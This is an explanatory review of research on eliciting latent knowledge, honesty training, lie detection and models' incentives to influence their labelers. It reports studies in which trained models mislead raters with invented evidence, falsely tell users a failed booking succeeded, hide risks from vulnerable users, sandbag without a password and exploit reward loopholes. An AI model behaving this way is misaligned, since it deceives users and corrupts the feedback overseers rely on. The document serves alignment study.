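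They also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding, according to another of Anthropic's reward models. *Unsupervised Elicitation* describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which an assistant based on Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

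The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to labelers' mistakes. Popular misconceptions form a recognizable pattern, so labels based on them might also have predicted one another well. ICM mostly found the true answers instead, which suggests that truth was the more prominent pattern for the 70-billion-parameter model in this experiment. But TruthfulQA's true answers also have surface features, such as negation, that would make labels predictable and may have helped the search.

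ICM can't find a concept that the model does not already connect with the task. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, labeled that one as better, and used ICM to pick the better poem. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task indicated a preference for the sun. This failure was easy to notice only because the researchers had the intended labels. A labeler's opinion could cause a failure that is harder to notice, because the opinion is related to the question and easy to predict. If all the SmartVault footage looks clean, for example, labeling by what the footage suggests would produce highly predictable labels with no contradictions.

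### What standard benchmarks leave out

ICM's results come mostly from benchmarks that, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, have three convenient properties: no feature is more prominent to the model than truth, the training examples are evenly divided between true and false, and every question has an answer the model could give. They built datasets that lack these properties and tested a range of methods on them, using versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as assistants.

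Some of the methods use easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on questions people can check and hoping the result carries over to questions they can't. The easy questions here were about which of two numbers is larger.

| Method | Labels | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | Compares the model's probabilities for the two possible answers |
| Bootstrapped examples | None | Puts the model's own labels in the prompt, asks it to label again, and repeats |
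| CCS and PCA probes | None | Look for a direction that separates each statement from its negation |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy questions | Applies a probe trained on the easy questions to the hard ones |
| Combined probe | Easy questions | Trains one probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together |
| Ensembles | None, or easy questions | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighted by agreement or by accuracy on the easy questions |

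They used bootstrapped examples instead of running ICM, because earlier work had found that these produce labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. For comparison, they gave some probes and prompts correct labels to see how well the models could do.

**Features more prominent than truth.** Canavan and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model pick the correct solution to each GSM8K problem from a pair. When they added a remark that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed one solution's tense. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion did the most damage because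 it was the most prominent of the three features to the model.

They also used datasets that had competing features from the start. LIAR contains political statements that can be sorted by factual accuracy or by political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. In a collection of comments from news sites, most methods, though not the bootstrapped examples, picked out toxic comments at least about as well as sexually explicit ones, even when the prompt asked for the sexually explicit ones. So the prompt's wording, which is the main way to tell an unsupervised method what to look for, often had less effect than whichever feature was most prominent in the model.

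Someone looking for malicious code will usually have unbalanced training data, with many harmless examples and few malicious ones. This should be a problem for CCS, which subtracts each group's average from the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts to remove the difference between the two words. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false. Both CCS and PCA did much worse when all the GSM8K solutions were correct. By the same reasoning, they should also have failed when all the solutions were incorrect, but they did about as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising.

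On a more realistic task, the methods had to distinguish harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe, which never used the unbalanced data, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller model. CCS had reached 0.75 with the smaller model on balanced data. The dataset also contains a possible shortcut, since 58% of the harmless sequences include commands from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones do.

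**Questions without an answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with statements of political values, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should give very high or very low scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political statements. To measure this, they calculated

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the math scores / variance of all scores, with equal weight on math and politics

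If the math scores have a variance of 9, the political scores have a variance of 1, and both have the same average, relative confidence is 4.5 / 5, or 90%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. A high score from any of these methods was therefore weak evidence that the model had an answer to the question.

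Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help. An unsupervised method might find the features that matter in the hard questions, while the easy labels rule out irrelevant ones. Training many probes might also find the right feature even if the most prominent one is wrong. The combinations recovered part of the lost accuracy in some tests, most clearly with the PCA ensembles on LIAR, but none did so reliably. On the computer commands, the combined methods did worse than the easy-to-hard probe alone with the larger model, so adding the unsupervised part seems to have reduced accuracy.

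They also tried a remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately, so that prominent but irrelevant features have less influence. This did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA when the prompt contained the professor's answer.

The tests leave out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong training, and the mixture of math and politics is so artificial that some methods just separated the two datasets. But the test with the professor's answer is close to the problem of a model predicting its labelers. The professor's answer was a random opinion about a math problem, and it led most of the methods away from an answer that the model could often have given. In ordinary use, developers would not notice this, because they use unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers for comparison.

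### Honesty training for dishonest models

Another approach is to train the model itself to be honest and then ask it. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by setting up five situations in which models give false answers. They did not let any technique use correct answers or examples from those situations.

They used Claude Sonnet 3.7 without fine-tuning in two of the situations. In one, it gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm, and in the other, instructions to play a role pressured it to lie. They fine-tuned models for the remaining three. One model followed encrypted instructions and denied it, one exploited the biases of reward models and hid this, and one solved math problems correctly only if the prompt contained a password.

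The honesty training used unrelated examples. In one, the model's instructions tell it to play down serious faults in a car, and the model is trained to admit that it has deceptive instructions when the user asks. Training on such examples raised the average honesty rate across the five situations from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, code or instructions had clearly less effect, so the improvement was not just a result of the models losing the ability to lie.

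Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. Showing a model its own statements and asking whether they were false gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for models trained to lie. After honesty training, this rose to 0.88. Probes did worse in early tests, and the researchers stopped working on them. When they trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on another, their best result with Claude Haiku 3.5 was about 0.82, while earlier researchers had reported 0.96 for a similar test on a Llama model. How well probes generalize seems to depend a lot on the model.

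The password-locked model is the closest of the five to a model that predicts its labelers, because it learned to reproduce a weaker source's answers, including the mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 when the password was missing and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 when it was present. Without the password, their best intervention recovered 58% of the model's unlocked performance. They were less sure that its wrong answers were lies, since it might believe them. When they had it write the user's next message, it pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones.

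### Why a model that predicts labelers is harder to test

In all of these experiments, the researchers could get the correct answer from the model by removing the hint of harm, supplying the password or replacing Bob with Alice. They used this to confirm that the model had the answer, and often to select questions. A human simulator may have no switch between true and false answers, and so no feature like the name Bob for developers to find.

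Honesty training might also fail to change a human simulator. Developers can only write honest responses about things they can check, such as deceptive instructions visible in the prompt. On those examples, an honest model and one that predicts what labelers consider honest give the same response, so the training doesn't favor either. If someone asked the human simulator whether its answer about the diamond had been honest, it would predict a labeler's opinion of that answer. The labeler has seen the footage and thinks the answer is true, so the simulator would say yes.

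Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They exclude genuine errors, and they describe a genuine belief as one that the model's behavior reflects across many contexts. If a human simulator called a stolen diamond safe in every context, that answer would fit their description of a genuine belief and so count as an error rather than a lie. Yet the predictor's state would still represent the theft, and a good enough probe could in principle find it. The definition therefore works for models that lie in some situations and tell the truth in others, but not for a model whose question-answering part consistently fails to use information that another part represents.

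How much this difference matters depends on what training on labels does to a model. Fine-tuning may only change which answer the model gives and leave its knowledge from pretraining in place, as apparently happened in the quirky models. Honesty training and probes would then have that knowledge to recover, and the password-locked model's improvement is encouraging. But if the model learned a subject mainly from labelers' answers, it may never have connected its own knowledge with the words in the question, and asking it to be honest would not make that connection.

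A closer test would train a model on answers from a single source that makes the same regular mistakes in every context, and withhold the correct answers until the end. The weak-to-strong experiments came close, but the researchers used the correct labels to fit the probe on the students' activations.

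## Whether predicting labelers gives a model a reason to influence them

A model's answers can change what their readers believe. If those readers later write labels or rate other answers, the model's output has affected the data that developers use to score it. The model could then lower its loss either by predicting labelers better or by making them easier to predict. Whether training rewards influencing labelers depends on when they write the labels and what developers do with the model's answers.

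*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the model's score. It is revealed if the learning method would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the trained model behaves that way. These definitions apply even if the model has no goal.

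### Labels written before the model answers

In ordinary supervised training, the labels exist before the model produces an answer. Suppose 55% of labelers answered "yes" to a question. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% has an average loss of about 0.69, and it can't lower that loss by being persuasive, because the labels are already fixed. Krueger and colleagues say there is no incentive to shift the data in this case. This applies to both the human simulator and the direct translator.

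A model trained this way can still mislead people, as a human simulator does about a stolen diamond, even though training never rewarded it for causing false beliefs. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behavior does not prohibit it, since the behavior may still occur incidentally.

The labels may also reflect an earlier model's influence. If people used last year's model and then labeled this year's data, they may now believe some of its mistakes. Training on those labels teaches the new model the same mistakes, but does not reward it for spreading more of them. That changes if developers keep collecting labels from people who read the new model's answers.

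### A human simulator that scores plans

Influence can also come from another part of the system. In the SmartVault, a search chooses the plans, and the reporter's answers can help score them. Suppose the developers have finished training the reporter, and the search is comparing two plans. One locks the doors, and the predictor gives the diamond a 95% chance of staying in the vault. The other puts a screen in front of the camera while a thief walks out, and the predictor gives the diamond a 1% chance.

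A direct translator scores locking the doors at 95% and using the screen at 1%, so the search chooses the doors. A human simulator instead predicts how confident a viewer would be after watching each plan's footage. If that is 95% for the doors and 99.9% for the screen, the search chooses the screen. This choice doesn't lower the simulator's loss, which depended on labels that people had already written. But the search now favors plans that fool viewers, as Christiano and colleagues warned.

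Besides hiding the theft, a plan can get a high score by changing people, if the score depends on how satisfied they will be in the planned future. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that is supposed to acquire resources and influence for its owners, who will later judge how well it did. Making money in a competitive economy is hard, and manipulating the owners into being happy with the result might be much easier.

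### Answers that make themselves come true

Suppose that people read the model's answer before labeling whether the diamond is in the vault. Without seeing an answer, 55% of labelers would say "yes". If the model answers "yes", 80% say "yes". If it answers "no", only 10% do, perhaps because people take a warning seriously.

| What labelers read first | Labelers who say "yes" | Labelers who say "no" | Labels that match the model's answer |
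|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 45% | 55% if it answers "yes", 45% if "no" |
| "Yes" | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| "No" | 10% | 90% | 90% |

A model that predicts what people would say without seeing its answer will answer "yes", while one that maximizes agreement with people who have read its answer will answer "no". Neither answer depends on where the diamond is. Most people agree with whichever answer they read, so either one would match what most of them say.

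Statisticians call this performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary theory assumes that a model faces a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

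performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data this model produced. Developers who retrain a stable model on that data get the same model back.

In the example, both "yes" and "no" are stable, but only "no" is optimal. Suppose developers begin with labels from people who have not read any model's answer. The first model answers "yes", 80% of the next labels are "yes", and every later model answers "yes" too. The developers never see the labels that "no" would have produced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality ["cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces"]. The developers might mistake the rise in agreement from 55% to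 80% for progress, although the model has learned nothing more about the vault.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions no efficient test can tell apart from the real outcomes.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a prediction can also make itself wrong. Suppose labelers distrust the model so much that only 30% say "yes" after reading the model's "yes", while 70% do after reading its "no". Neither answer is stable, because most labelers disagree with whichever one they read, so each round of retraining reverses the model's answer.

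### Forecasts in percentages

A model that states a probability can end up with a forecast that is correct and yet scores badly. Suppose the model tells labelers that the answer is "yes" with probability q, and that their response varies evenly between the two extremes in the table:

share who say "yes" = 0.10 + 0.70 × q

Developers start with a forecast that 55% of labelers will say "yes", and 48.5% of the labelers who read it do. The retrained model forecasts 48.5%, which leads 44% to say "yes", and the forecasts keep falling to one third. At that point a third of labelers say "yes", so the forecast is accurate and retraining stops changing it.

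This accurate forecast has an average loss of about 0.22, measured by squared error. A forecast of 100% would have a loss of 0.20, because a fifth of labelers would disagree with it, and a forecast of 0% would have a loss of 0.10. Both extreme forecasts misstate the share of labelers who say "yes", but they make labelers' answers more uniform, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

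Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. When people respond weakly to the model, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. Their example is a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which equals the coin's actual chance of heads under that forecast. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time.

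When people respond more strongly to a model's predictions, the gap between the model that retraining settles on and the best possible one can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk, meaning the highest expected loss on the data that results from its own deployment. Retraining therefore doesn't reliably find the answers that would most reduce the model's loss by influencing people. This gives some protection against learned manipulation, but a stable model may simply be repeating the beliefs it helped to create.

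### When learners exploit their influence

Ordinary retraining misses the better-scoring "no" because each step of gradient descent fits the model to the existing labels without calculating how a different answer would have changed them. The incentive to influence labelers is still there, but finding it requires comparing the results of giving different answers.

Krueger and colleagues tested when this happens. They call a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes "auto-induced distributional shift". Their simplest test asks a learner to predict two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just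 over 0.5 for the first number lowers this to about 1.25, because it adds about 0.25 to the error on the first number but removes the error of 1 on the second.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by continuing to predict zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that had made their own future easier got better scores, so they were copied more often. Large populations often failed the test, even though each learner was still using ordinary gradient descent on the same loss.

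An agent can learn to sacrifice immediate reward even when its training method doesn't look ahead. In another test, an agent could give up some reward now for a larger reward on the next step. Krueger and colleagues trained it with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and set the method to count only immediate reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept making the sacrifice 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to make a new sacrifice on the same step that it received the reward from the last one. The method then counted that reward as an immediate benefit of the new sacrifice.

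Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, and people who dislike what they see tend to leave, so some shift in readers' interests was built into the simulation. Adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, so weaker learners apparently could not exploit the incentive.

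The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from changing an environment went to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Developers could similarly rotate models among groups of labelers, but this result gives them little reason to rely on it.

Companies can create the same kind of selection without population-based training. Suppose a developer releases one version of a model that says "yes" and another that says "no", then keeps the version whose users agree with it more often. The developer will keep the "no" version, because its users agree with it 90% of the time, even if neither version's training accounted for influence.

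### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning makes this comparison part of training. The model tries several answers, people or a stand-in for them score each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If labelers in the example approve an answer when they agree with it after reading it, "yes" gets 80% approval and "no" gets 90%. The model will learn to say "no", and any argument that makes "no" more convincing will raise its reward further.

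In practice, the scores usually come from a reward model trained on past ratings. Its parameters are fixed, so the answers can't change how it scores claims about the vault. But if misleading arguments often persuaded the original raters, the reward model will have learned to give such arguments high scores, and answers that exploit this may also persuade later readers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another of the same size to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and a more general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. Programs earned the reward if they passed the two simplest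 tests, a rule meant to imitate raters who wrote only two or three simple tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved the models' output more often and made more mistakes in judging it.

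| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong output accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong output accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

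The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of appearing correct. Accuracy improved, and wrong output misled raters much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

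ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review by other researchers of the code behind these results, concludes that major bugs may account for much of the evidence because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. The reviewers fixed the bugs for one experiment and found no support for the original claims, though they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a discussion of the review, a commenter disagrees with Wen's reported defense of the setup as realistic. If the reviewers are right, the experiment shows that people will accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a badly flawed reward, but not that standard approval training has this effect.

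### Users who reward the wrong answer

Developers can also train on ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users, most of them played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. The researchers repeatedly trained another copy of that model on conversations that had received especially good or bad ratings. This copy had already had ordinary safety training, but it learned harmful behavior within a few rounds.

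Some of this was agreement with what users already wanted or believed, which didn't require the model to change anybody's mind. The model learned to support users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft, and to endorse extreme political opinions. Raters also preferred this kind of agreement, as discussed in earlier sections.

Two other cases do involve influence. In one, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt that they wanted the trip. In the other, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug for the first time. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more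 users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this second setup is unrealistic.

In another experiment, only some users were easy to manipulate. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose vulnerable users approve harmful advice 90% of the time and good advice 40% of the time, while everyone else approves harmful advice 10% of the time and good advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone good advice gets 79.2% approval, and giving everyone harmful advice gets 11.6%. Giving harmful advice only to the vulnerable 2% gets 80.2%, one percentage point more than giving everyone good advice.

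Williams and colleagues could not reliably prevent the manipulation. Mixing in safety training reduced it only slightly while improving the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulation shows that feedback with these flaws can teach a model to manipulate people, but not how often real users give such feedback.

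### Influence without an accurate model of the judge

A model may not need to predict its judge well to find answers that score highly. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a model learned by reinforcement to exploit loopholes in simulated regulations, but when asked which of two plans the scoring system would prefer, it was right only 53.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules rather than the scorer's preferences. The scorer was a language model, so the result provides little direct evidence about human labelers. But it suggests that developers can't rule out exploitation of a score just because the model predicts the scorer's verdicts poorly.

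There is much stronger evidence that current models can persuade people when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. One group was 56 elite debaters, who chose the political issues, researched them for about eight hours each and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

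The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and faster. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still did 4.1 points better than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, the difference disappeared.

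Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade, so these experiments measured their ability to do it. They are not evidence that training on labels gives a model a reason to persuade, or leads it to persuade without instructions. They are some evidence that current models could influence labelers, at least on political opinions. Shorter answers might reduce the influence, but even the limited AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points.

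### A model whose goal is to match labels

Influence can come from training or from a search, but a trained model might also have a goal of its own, such as matching as many future labels as it can. Such a model could look for opportunities to influence people even where training had never rewarded doing so. It might prefer predictable labelers, because their labels can be forecast with less loss. If labelers are split 55 to 45, even a perfect forecaster has an average logarithmic loss of about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.33 if they are split 90 to 10, and close to zero if they always agree with the model.

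Which labelers the model would prefer depends on exactly how its goal counts success. Let u be 1 if the labeler says "yes" and 0 otherwise, let q be the model's forecast, and let Q be the actual probability of "yes". Two possible scores are

−(u − q)² and 2qu − q²

A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts can still give a model a reason to influence its labelers. Both scores are highest on average when the model's forecast, q, equals Q, the probability that labelers say "yes". But with an honest forecast, the squared-error score averages −Q(1 − Q), which is highest when labelers are certain to say "yes" or certain to say "no". The other score averages Q², which is highest when they are certain to say "yes". If the model could move Q from 55% to either 10% or 80% by some means other than its forecast, it would score better on average at 10% under squared error and at 80% under the other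 score.

The argument holds only if the model's goal extends to future labels, including labels that its own actions affect. A model whose goal was to match only the current label, or the label a person would have given without its influence, would gain nothing from changing people. The model must also be able to affect labelers, understand how they would respond, and have reason to expect that the benefit of influencing them would outweigh any failures to match labels in the meantime. None of the experiments described here shows a model with such a goal.

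A model that knows the truth could also improve its score by teaching its labelers, because it can perfectly predict people who always recognize the truth. Whether it would gain more from teaching them or from encouraging blind trust depends on which is easier. For a theft that no viewer could detect, encouraging trust may well be easier, because the model would not have to explain how the theft worked.

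### Labels from people who have not read the answer

One remedy is to collect labels only from people whom the answer could not have influenced. The best-known version is the counterfactual oracle, proposed by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. After the AI writes its answer, a random process occasionally erases it before anyone can read it, and developers score only the erased answers. For example, they might erase one answer in 100 and ask people to label the scenes those answers were about. People can read the other 99 answers, but these don't affect the score.

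A model that aims for a high score should answer as if nobody will read its answer, because the answer is scored only if nobody does. Given the same two answers as before, it says "yes", which matches 55% of the uninfluenced labels, instead of "no", which would match 45%. The model gains nothing from "no" being more persuasive.

This method removes the reward for using the answer to persuade labelers, but the labels are still people's opinions, so training on them still rewards the human simulator wherever labelers are predictably wrong. Developers also get only one usable label for every 100 answers, and some of the erased answers may be warnings that somebody needed to read.

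The people who label an erased scene may also have read the model's answers about other scenes. If they learned from those answers to trust clean footage, their new labels will reflect that trust, even though they never saw the model's answer about the erased scene. Training that scores each answer separately doesn't reward such long-term influence, but a method that compares whole models over time could. A goal-directed AI might also affect people in some other way that the erasure doesn't prevent.

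Approval training is harder to change in this way because people can't rate an answer they haven't read. For questions with a few fixed answers, developers could ask people to answer independently and then compare their answers with the model's. For an essay or a long program, a person or an AI system has to evaluate the text itself, and the text may be more convincing than it should be.

### Judges who are not part of the outcome

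For AI systems that make plans, Christiano and colleagues suggest separating the people who judge an outcome from the people who live in it. Suppose a plan would leave its owners poor but delighted. If those owners judge the plan, manipulating them improves the plan's score. If people from a different possible future judge it, the manipulation doesn't help, because it never affected them. These judges would learn about the outcome by asking the AI what it predicts. However, the judges might want different things from the people they were judging for, which Christiano and colleagues consider a serious complication.

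Separation alone doesn't deal with manipulation that the judges can't recognize. Christiano and colleagues imagine somebody who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong in the meantime, and even an AI that answers honestly about matters people understand might not reveal the problem, because people can't tell whether an outcome came from chance or from a clever plan that works for reasons beyond their understanding.

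Their suggestion relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. Before watching, the person would have had no strong preference among many possible advertisements. If 999 out of 1,000 of these would have left them uninterested in paperclips, the AI should treat the effect of the other one as unrepresentative. This method doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement worked, but it does require the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if other people, including adversaries, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it could.

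An unusual outcome can also be the healthy one. Suppose people can think clearly only in air with a certain mix of gases, and slowly lose their reason in any other. Most versions of a person would go mad across the many possible atmospheres, so averaging over them would treat madness as normal. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in.

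The separation also depends on the reporter, because the judges know the other future only through the AI's answers. If those answers come from a human simulator, a plan that falsified the footage would get the judges' approval without influencing them.
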